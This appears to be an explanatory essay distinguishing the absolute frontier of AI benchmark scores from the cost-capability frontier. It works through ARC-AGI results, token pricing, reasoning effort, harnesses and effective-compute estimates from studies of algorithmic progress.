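# Higher Scores and Lower Costs: The Absolute Frontier and the Cost-Capability Frontier in AI Progress

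## What is measured when AI is said to improve

Artificial intelligence (AI) can improve in two ways. The best score that any system reaches on a task can go up, or the cost of reaching a given score can go down. People call both progress, and the same research often brings both. But either can happen without the other, so someone who tracks only one can miss a large change in the other.

Two results from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference. Both concern ARC-AGI, a family of reasoning tests that the researcher François Chollet devised and the ARC Prize foundation runs. The puzzles are new to whoever attempts them, so remembered facts help little.

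### A record and a price cut

GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, holds the record on ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the family. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on September 3, 2026, reports a score of 62.7% at a total cost of about $26,000. The test consists of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the system sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, so 62.7% is not the share of puzzles solved. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as people did. The best verified score was 0.51% when the test launched in March and 7.78% in July, about an eighth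 of Astra's score.

The price cut came five weeks before Astra's record, on an older test, ARC-AGI-2. The test consists of static puzzles, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each one. On July 31, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash, the smaller of its two main models. It scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. In December 2025, the best verified result ARC Prize had reported on the test was 54% at $30 per task, from a system that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek's model therefore beat that result at 1/750 of the price.

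The factor of 750 somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the last points of a record score tend to be very expensive and a slightly lower score was already much cheaper. A footnote in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 52.9% for $1.90 per task, about one point below Poetiq's system at a sixteenth of its price. Measured against GPT-5.2, the price fell by a factor of nearly 50 in under eight months. That is still a large drop, but not an unusual one. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, found that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. No cheap system in 2025 came close to 61.4%. The winning entry in that year's ARC Prize contest, which ran under a tight limit on computing, reached 24% at $0.20 per task.

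Astra's result doesn't show what a user can get for a few cents, and DeepSeek's doesn't show what the strongest systems can do when cost is no limit.

### Models, parameters, tokens and scores

Both systems are language models, programs that take in a text and continue it one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and a million tokens come to roughly 750,000 English words. Companies charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens the model produces (output) than for those it takes in (input).

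A model's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size, though it has become harder to interpret. Inferse's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists 284 billion parameters for the model, of which only 13 billion are active for any one token, because its mixture-of-experts design routes each token through a small part of the network. V4 Flash's running cost depends mainly on the 13 billion active parameters, but storing the model requires all 284 billion.

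A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for others to download and run. DeepSeek does this. It released a later model, V4.1-Flash, in September under the MIT license, which allows commercial use, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Open weights matter for both kinds of progress because once people can download a model that reaches a given score, its developer can no longer withdraw it or raise its price for everyone.

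A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends on both the model and the software around it, which researchers call a harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, Astra scored 62.7%. With a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, and the cost fell to about $19,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three months later Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second kind of harness and 70.3% with the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%. Comparing record scores therefore requires knowing the date and harness for each.

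Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark in ways that do not carry over to real work. Epoch AI's overview of software progress in AI treats this as a reason to be only slightly more skeptical of fast measured gains, because models do generalize to some extent, but it acknowledges that this judgment is imprecise. ARC Prize limits the problem by testing on tasks that it does not publish. Cheap, specialized systems still do well on its tests, including ones that nobody would expect to write an essay. Faisal mentions one with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-2.

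### Training cost and running cost

Training a model and running it are separate costs. Researchers measure training by its compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Inference cost is the cost of running the trained model on a task, which equals the price per token times the number of tokens.

Both factors can mislead when taken alone. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* lists the model at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, against medians of $0.25 and $0.88 for comparable models. But the model generated 210 million tokens on the company's index of nine benchmarks, while the median model generated 62 million. The whole run cost $72.02, of which output tokens account for about $59. The model's cost advantage was therefore much smaller than its output price, less than a third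 of the median, would suggest, although it also scored 50 on the index against a median of 17.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. The release also came with record benchmark scores, so a single announcement can include both kinds of progress. A given task may not have become cheaper, though. If the new model wrote 25% more tokens on it, the output would cost the same as before despite the 20% price cut.

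Price is also an imperfect measure of cost. DeepSeek charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours as at other times, even though the model does the same work. Most measurements of cost still rely on prices because outsiders can see them.

### Why the two costs used to move together

For years, a model's training compute was a fair guide to its running cost, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has *N* active parameters. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2*N* FLOP. Training has to do this for every token of the training text and then work backward through the network to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much again. With *D* tokens of training text, the total is

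training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

while running the model costs about 2*N* per token. Developers who wanted a better model raised *N* and *D* together. If *D* grows in proportion to *N*, training compute grows with the square of *N*, and the running cost per token grows with the square root of training compute. A model with 100 times the training compute would then cost about ten times as much per token to run.

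The number of tokens per answer hardly varied among older models. They answered immediately, so the length of an answer depended on the question rather than on the amount of reasoning. A larger training run therefore raised both the score and the cost per answer in a fairly predictable ratio, and training compute alone was enough for a decent estimate of both.

### How reasoning models loosened the link

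A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning. After the initial training on text, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model gradually learns to break problems into parts, check its work and start again when an approach fails.

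These models use so many tokens because the computation per token is fixed at about 2*N* FLOP, however hard the problem. To do more computation on a hard problem, a model has to write more tokens, and the customer pays for each one at the output price.

A trained model no longer has a single score. ARC Prize tested V4 Flash at three settings of reasoning effort, and it scored 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum. The parameters and training compute were the same each time, so the 15-point difference came entirely from how the model was run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score, showing such results as a line of connected points and a system that answers in one shot as a single point. It notes that the lines typically flatten out as thinking time increases.

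More effort does not always cost more. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 run the other way:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, harness that keeps reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

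In the standard harness, Astra cost little more than half as much at maximum effort as at medium effort and scored 24 points higher. ARC Prize's explanation is that Astra finishes the games in fewer actions when it thinks harder, and every action requires another call to the model. Long interactive tasks may often show the same pattern, since an early mistake adds to the cost of many later steps. On single puzzles, which have no later steps to save, extra thinking mostly adds cost.

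Reinforcement learning has also weakened the connection from the training side. The News International's *DeepSeek launches upgraded V4-Flash API with big agent gains* (2026) reports that the July version of V4 Flash has the same structure and size as the preview version, and that DeepSeek redid only the post-training, the stage after the initial training on text. A model can thus improve without more computation per token. Outsiders usually do not know how much compute post-training takes. Epoch AI's overview reports that, across the field, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, even as post-training has become central.

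Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which can avoid much of the work that went into training the teacher. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation is therefore a very good way to lower the cost of a known capability, but it is much less clear how far it can help reach a new one. Many small reasoning models are trained on the worked solutions of larger models, so their training compute can be low for their scores, while their running cost depends on the length of their reasoning.

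Observers therefore now have to measure training compute, running cost and score separately, and three practical decisions depend on which of these people follow.

The absolute frontier, the best score at any price, is the measure to use when forecasting when AI will first do something, such as find a flaw in a widely used encryption scheme. A forecast of when thousands of small firms will hand their bookkeeping to AI needs the cost-capability frontier, because it depends on the price of a score that AI may already have reached.

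Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed. A developer that can now repeat last year's result with a tenth of the compute should be credited with ten times as much compute for its next, larger model only if the saving carries over to results that nobody has reached yet, and a saving from distillation might not.

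Laws such as the European Union's AI Act attach extra duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The threshold made sense as a stand-in for capability while compute and capability rose together. Regulators now have to decide whether the law is meant to cover the most capable models in the world or every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, including a small model that learned it from a larger one.

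## The two frontiers defined

For a given benchmark and date *t*, *S(t)* is the set of pairs (*c*, *s*) for every system that people can run on the benchmark that day, where *c* is the system's cost per task and *s* is its score. Both kinds of progress are changes in this set.

A system here means a model plus anything else that affects its cost or score, such as the reasoning effort, the harness and the price. One model therefore usually has several pairs of cost and score. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has three on ARC-AGI-2, one for each effort setting. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiles past prices for running benchmarks and counts a model again whenever its price changed. Its data for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, include 138 pairs from 93 models.

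### Four measures from one set

The absolute frontier is the highest score in the set:

*A(t)* = the largest *s* among all pairs in *S(t)*.

The minimum cost of a score is the lowest cost at which any system reaches at least that score:

*C(s, t)* = the smallest cost among pairs that score *s* or more.

If no system scores that high, the minimum cost is infinite. The budget-capped frontier is the best score available to someone who can spend at most *b* per task:

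*B(b, t)* = the largest score among pairs that cost *b* or less.

*B* and *C* contain the same information, because a budget of *b* is enough to reach a score of *s* exactly when *C(s, t)* ≤ *b*. With no limit on the budget, *B* equals *A*.

The cost-capability frontier, also called the Pareto frontier and written *P(t)*, is the set of cost-score pairs that no other pair dominates. One system dominates another if it scores at least as high and costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, the frontier pairs form the corners of a rising staircase whose height at cost *b* is *B(b, t)*.

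An entire model can lie off the cost-capability frontier. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 as three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) compares their costs and their scores on the company's index of benchmarks across effort levels. For every Terra setting, some Sol or Luna setting either scores higher at no extra cost or scores the same for less.

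The absolute frontier is the highest-scoring point on the cost-capability frontier. No system dominates the top-scoring system, or the cheapest one if several tie, because none scores higher and none matches its score for less money. Every new record therefore extends the cost-capability frontier, however much the record-setting system costs.

A new system can also join the cost-capability frontier without raising *A(t)*, by being the cheapest way to reach a score below the record. Since the staircase has one top step and usually several lower ones, most changes to it set no record. When ARC Prize summed up its 2025 contest, the best commercial model it had verified on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 per task. GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, which pushed Opus 4.5 off the frontier but did not set a record, because Poetiq's system had already scored 54%.

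If systems never left the set, *A* could only rise and *C* could only fall. In practice, companies retire models and raise prices. Gundlach and colleagues found some price increases in their data, generally because cheap hosting services had stopped offering an old model. They left those increases out, which makes sense for measuring technology, but customers who depended on the old model still paid more.

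### A worked example

Suppose that in year 1, one system scores 80 at $100 per task and another scores 60 at $5. In year 2, a new system scores either 80 at $2 (case A) or 82 at $3,000 (case B).

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2, case A | Year 2, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute frontier | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Minimum cost of 60 | $5 | $2 | $5 |
| Minimum cost of 80 | $100 | $2 | $100 |
| Minimum cost of 82 | infinite | infinite | $3,000 |
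| Best score for $10 or less | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Best score for $5,000 or less | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Cost-capability frontier | 60 at $5, 80 at $100 | 80 at $2 | 60 at $5, 80 at $100, 82 at $3,000 |

In case A the new system dominates both old ones, so the frontier shrinks from two systems to one. Everyone who can pay at least $2 per task is better off. A user with $10 per task gains 20 points, and a user who was paying $100 gets the same score and saves $98. The record score does not change, so anyone who tracks only records would report no progress that year.

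In case B the record rises by two points, but this helps only people who can pay 30 times the price of the old record holder. The cost of every score that was already available stays the same.

In case A, the minimum cost of scoring 60 falls even though the new system scores 80, because the definition counts any system that scores *at least* 60. In one of their analyses, Gundlach and colleagues instead sort models into score ranges and follow the cheapest models within each range, so a range around 60 would miss the new system. This method can understate how far the price of a modest score has fallen, because the cheapest model that reaches that score may now be one that scores much higher.

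### A record bought by repetition

The definitions place no limit on how a system earns its score, so a developer can run the same model on a task many times and combine the answers. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with an early version of its reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC-AGI family. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two settings on 100 unpublished tasks:

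| Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

By the definition above, 87.5% was the absolute frontier. However, the larger run that produced it cost $456,000, and ARC Prize's public leaderboard limited runs to $10,000, so the 75.7% result took first place there. That leaderboard is a real example of a budget-capped frontier.

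The extra 1,018 samples raised the score by 11.8 points at about 175 times the price, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests, estimated 15 points per tenfold increase across different systems, though few of the surveyed papers report costs. Repeated sampling was thus a poor way to spend money, even by this benchmark's standards. It also needed a strong model. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra computing would have brought GPT-4 to these scores, and the newer GPT-4o had reached only 5%.

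The cost figures are uncertain because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize used the prices of related models instead and revised its figures twice. The table now uses $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro. One row for a different set of tasks still implies about $600 per million, apparently left over from an earlier revision. At that rate, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 per task.

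Matching the record became cheap quickly. The survey by Vahdati and colleagues covers results up to February 2026, and with the two o3 runs added, the picture on ARC-AGI-1 was as follows:

| System | Score | Cost per task | Undominated within this list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | No, Opus 4.6 dominates it |
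| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | No, Opus 4.6 dominates it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 | Yes |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | No, Gemini 3 Flash dominates it |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | $1.01 | No, Gemini 3 Flash dominates it |

The minimum cost of scoring 87.5% fell from $4,560 to at most $1.88 in 14 months, a factor of about 2,400. Vahdati and colleagues calculate a smaller factor of 390, from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and attribute it mostly to fewer parallel runs rather than better algorithms. They are right that the record run is a misleading starting point, since its last points were so expensive. But fewer runs would not have been enough without better models, because o3 with six samples reached only 75.7%. That six-sample run is a fairer starting point, and Gemini 3 Flash beat its score at about 1/150 of the cost. Dropping from six samples to one explains at most a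 factor of six. The remaining factor of about 25 comes from cheaper tokens, shorter reasoning and any error in the assumed o3 price.

### Benchmarks that run out

No system can score above 100%, so on a benchmark that AI has nearly solved, cost is the only thing left to improve. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September with the harness that keeps its reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%.

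A model that matches people's efficiency scores 100%, and one that needed a tenth as many actions would score no higher, so models can keep improving after they reach a full score. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The cost-capability frontier still separates Astra's configurations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort settings in each of two harnesses, producing 12 pairs of cost and score. Ten of them are dominated. The other two are 98.6% for $17,332 and 99.9% for $18,817, both with the harness that retains reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than an average, so the 1.3-point difference could be noise, and the true frontier might have only one corner.

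The same policy caps a run at $10,000, and all 12 Astra runs cost more than that. ARC Prize published them anyway and described the best result in each harness as state of the art. Under a strict cap, Astra would not have moved the frontier on ARC-AGI-3.

A one-point gain in score is also harder near the top of the scale than in the middle. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert each score to its logit, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which makes going from 98% to 99% as big a step as going from 50% to 67%. This does not help at 100%, where the logit is infinite. Eventually a harder test is needed, and ARC Prize releases one roughly every year. The best score then drops close to zero, so a chart of records on successive tests does not show a single quantity over time.

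### Systems that outsiders cannot run

The version of o3 that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the highest score any system had reached by April 2025, was never on sale. When OpenAI released o3 that month, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was a different one. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize still called o3 at medium effort the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

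The absolute frontier, understood as the best score any system has reached, covers all existing systems. A cost-capability frontier that relies on published prices can cover only the systems outsiders can use. The argument that every record extends the cost-capability frontier therefore works only if both frontiers cover the same systems. An unreleased model can raise the absolute frontier without changing the public cost-capability frontier for months.

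Whether to count unreleased internal models depends on the question. They should be included when asking when a dangerous capability first exists, but not when asking what a small firm can buy. Observers outside the companies mostly see only released models. ARC Prize's policy is to test public models from established providers, and if it does test an unreleased model, it may publish the results as late as 30 days after the release. Public records are therefore a lower bound on what exists, and their dates can be late.

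### What exists and what could exist

All four measures describe systems that somebody has built and tested. The best system that people could have built by the same date may be much better, and sometimes only a small change is missing. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, it turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between requests, and the other condenses long conversations. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the better result had been available since the model came out, and the measured frontier was too low.

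Combining existing systems can also beat the measured frontier. In year 1 of the worked example, a user could send a quarter of the tasks, chosen at random, to the $100 system and the rest to the $5 one. The average score would be 65 and the average cost $28.75. A new system that scored 65 at $40 would be on the cost-capability frontier because no single system dominates it, even though this mixture reaches the same score for $11.25 less. To account for such mixtures, one can draw straight lines between the corners of the staircase and ignore any corner that falls below such a line.

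It is much harder to know what a developer could have achieved by training a new model with known methods and more compute. Nobody can observe that directly, so estimates of effective compute have to extrapolate.

### Which cost?

So far *c* has meant money per task, but people use the word "cost" for at least six different things:

| Cost | What it counts | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The size of the model, and so the memory needed to hold it | Whoever hosts the model |
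| Training compute | The arithmetic done once, to make the model | The developer |
| Price per token | What a customer pays for each piece of text | The customer |
| Cost per task | Price per token times the number of tokens | The customer |
| Cost per solved task | Cost per task, adjusted for failures | The customer |
| Time | How long a task takes | Whoever is waiting |

Each of these cost measures has its own frontier, and a model can be on one but not another. Training compute is especially easy to undercount for distilled models, because the teacher model's training compute is often left out.

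A model can be on the frontier of score against parameter count by only a small margin. Thinking Machines released Inkling Small in July 2026. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it scored 40 on the index with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. No open-weight model of its size or smaller scored higher. The larger Inkling scored 41 with 41 billion active parameters and was off the frontier, because GLM-5.2 scored 51 with 40 billion active parameters. The day after Artificial Analysis published these figures, a DeepSeek update raised V4 Flash's score from 40 to 50 without changing its size. V4 Flash still did not dominate Inkling Small, but only because it is about 3% larger.

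The updated V4 Flash was far ahead on cost per task. The software developer Simon Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart that showed it alone at the cheap end, at about $0.028 per task. It was far from the frontier on token use, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort had set a new frontier for score against output tokens, using about 15,000 tokens per task and scoring higher than GLM-5.2. Inkling Small needed about 24,000 tokens per task, or 131 million for the whole index, compared with V4 Flash's 210 million. V4 Flash's tokens were so cheap that the extra usage hardly mattered to a customer's bill, though it matters more to someone waiting for the answer.

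A lower-priced model can even take longer. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines* lists Inkling 2 Small at $0.18 per million tokens and the older Inkling Small at $0.22, but the newer model takes 28.5 minutes per task and the older one 5.3. Running more samples, by contrast, can raise cost much more than time. The o3 run with 1,024 samples cost about 175 times as much as the run with six but took only about 11 times as long, because a computer can work on many samples in parallel. In a simulation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra therefore dominates Sol on time, regardless of cost.

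In a comparison on several costs at once, one system dominates another only if it is at least as good on score and on every cost. Each added cost makes dominance harder to achieve, so more systems are undominated, and with enough costs nearly all of them are. A claim that a model is "on the frontier" therefore means little unless it specifies the costs.

The cost per solved task depends on what happens after a failure. The simplest version divides the cost per task by the score. On ARC-AGI-1 that gives $0.20 for Gemini 3 Flash and $7.47 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which makes the cheap model look like the obvious choice. But this treats failures as free, apart from the price of another attempt. If each failure costs *h* dollars to put right, the expected cost of a task is

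*c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

With the figures above, Gemini 3 Flash is the cheapest choice as long as a failure costs less than about $21. Opus 4.6 is cheapest between $21 and about $176, and Deep Think is cheapest above that. GPT-5.2 Pro is not the right choice at any value of *h*, because Opus 4.6 is both cheaper and more accurate. The frontier contains several systems because users differ in how much a mistake costs them.

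Comparisons between AI and people also depend on which costs are counted. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average worker on an online job platform solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They value the worker's time at $0.30 to $0.60 per task, while ARC Prize paid people about $5. Gemini 3 Flash dominates the average worker at either price, scoring 84.7% at $0.17 per task on a set that ARC Prize considers harder. This contradicts the statement in Vahdati and colleagues' survey that AI costs 10 to 100 times as much as a person for comparable results. If only the brain's energy use is counted, a task takes about 2,400 joules, or roughly a hundredth of a cent at the electricity price ARC Prize assumes. The average worker is then back on the frontier, at less than a thousandth of the price of Gemini 3 Flash.

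## Effective compute and when the two kinds of gain are interchangeable

A developer with a more efficient training method can train an equally good model and keep the savings, which lowers the minimum cost of a score that models have already reached. Or it can spend as much as before and try to train a better model, which may raise the absolute frontier. Researchers often count both as the same gain in effective compute. This is correct under certain conditions, most of which real training methods violate to some degree.

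### A calculation from 2020

The idea comes from a paper by Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* compared how much compute it took to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Accuracy was measured on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations.

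Measured in training compute, the minimum cost of reaching an old score had thus fallen by a factor of 44. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these two factors to estimate that effective compute in the largest runs had grown by a factor of 7.5 million.

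To give the product a meaning, they imagined scaling up the methods of 2012 until the results matched those of 2018 systems. This scaling could use more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Effective compute is the amount of compute this would take. They first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped that version because nobody can observe it.

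Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. They derived the factor of 25 from the reduction in compute needed to match an old image classifier, but applied it to systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself Go. The product is therefore correct only if the same saving applies to those systems.

### One gain read two ways

A simple model shows when it does:

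score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*E* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute, not the minimum-cost function *C(s, t)*, and *E* is the compute efficiency gain over a reference algorithm, for which *E* = 1. Effective compute is the product *E* × *C*. The slope *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

If a new method multiplies *E* by *g*, the score at the same training compute rises by *b* × log₁₀(*g*), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A developer that only wants the old score can instead divide *C* by *g*, which leaves *E* × *C* unchanged. On a chart of score against the logarithm of compute, the new method's line is the old line shifted left, which for a straight, upward-sloping line is the same as shifting it up.

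If *b* is 10 points and *g* is 4, the developer can reach the old score with a quarter of the compute, or score 6 points higher with the same compute. It can also split the gain and score 3 points higher with half the compute. If it has five times as much compute as before, its effective compute grows 20-fold and its score rises by 13 points.

Under this model, the minimum training compute for every score falls by a factor of *g*, and the best score rises by the same number of points at every compute budget. The absolute frontier rises by that amount too, but only once somebody uses the new method to train a model at the scale of the previous record holder.

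Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted this model to real systems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A year of better algorithms and data raised scores by about 0.3 points at fixed compute, which they equate with reaching the same score using about one-sixth of the compute.

The exchange rate between points and compute depends on the slope, which is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.46 points in the Llama 2 family but only 0.28 in the Llama 3.1 family. A gain of 0.3 points therefore equals a 4.5-fold saving in compute at the Llama 2 slope and a 12-fold saving at the Llama 3.1 slope. They trust the Llama 3.1 figure less, though they could not explain why it was so low.

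The model also treats every improvement as extra compute, though some might act more like extra data. This simplification seems reasonable for image classifiers. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), innovations that acted like extra compute explained 4 to 11 times as much of the variation in performance as innovations that acted like extra data.

The two readings of a gain are interchangeable under four premises:

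- The old and new curves are parallel, so the gain is the same at every scale.
- Neither method runs into a ceiling.
- Somebody could really have scaled up the old method.
- Gains multiply as they accumulate over the years.

### When the new curve is steeper

Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of training compute. Suppose the old method scores 10*x* and the new one scores 12*x* − 4.

| *x* | Old score | New score | *x* at which the old method matches the new score | Gain |
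|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 1× |
| 4 | 40 | 44 | 4.4 | 2.5× |
| 6 | 60 | 68 | 6.8 | 6.3× |

This gain depends on scale. Switching saves no compute for someone who wants a score of 20, but a developer at *x* = 6 gets a result that would have taken the old method 6.3 times as much compute.

The two readings also no longer agree. If the developer at *x* = 6 only needs the old score of 60, the new method reaches it at *x* = 5.33, a compute saving of only 4.6 times. The advantage is smaller for smaller training runs. A steeper curve therefore improves the best scores more than it reduces the compute needed to match old ones.

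Hans Gundlach, who led the study of benchmark prices discussed earlier, also led the main experiments on this question, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The experiments compared two designs for language models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design until about 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes on the same web text and measured the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

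The Transformer matched the LSTM with 6.3 times less compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and with 26 times less at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the two figures are 7.9 and 29. In the revised fits, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly with the 0.28th power of the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase.

Most other innovations they tested had no such effect. They built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later refinements, including changes to how the network normalizes its internal signals and tracks word order. Its curve was almost parallel to the modern Transformer's, and the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient.

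The exception was a change in how developers divide their compute. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases parameters and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two using published formulas rather than experiments. Switching to the Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but saves nearly a factor of 10 in compute at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

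They then extended their curves to that larger scale, which they took as the frontier of 2025. In the first version of the paper, a modern Transformer was 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule nearly 10, and everything else less than 3. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, the total is only 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 21,400× gain therefore comes from using a few inventions at a larger scale, and is unavailable to a developer with a small budget.

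However, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so extrapolating to 10²³ covers about six orders of magnitude, and a small error in slope becomes a large error in the result. The revised paper tests this sensitivity at about 10²² FLOP, where its central estimate is 3,360×. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves that estimate to 485× or 35,860×. Epoch AI also points out that scale dependence might itself vary with scale, so the curves could bend within the extrapolated range.

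Systems that other people trained provide a rough check on the extrapolation. Hernandez and Brown found that the first Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 LSTM translation system, but only 9 times less to match a better LSTM system that Google built in 2016. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 91× at the scale of that Transformer. Translation is a different task, so the figures need not agree, but they suggest that the extrapolation may overestimate the gain. There is good evidence that the gain grows with scale within the measured range, but its size at the frontier is mostly guesswork.

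### Which innovations depend on scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, similarly distinguish compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the training run is large. They use published results to classify the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent, and layer normalization and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) as compute-independent.

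They also trained small language models at two sizes. The compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. This trend with size is expected, but both models were too small to show the large gains that should appear at greater scale.

Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with a constant 2× gain, based on other people's results. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with scale, one with a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20× at 10²⁰. If those studies are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

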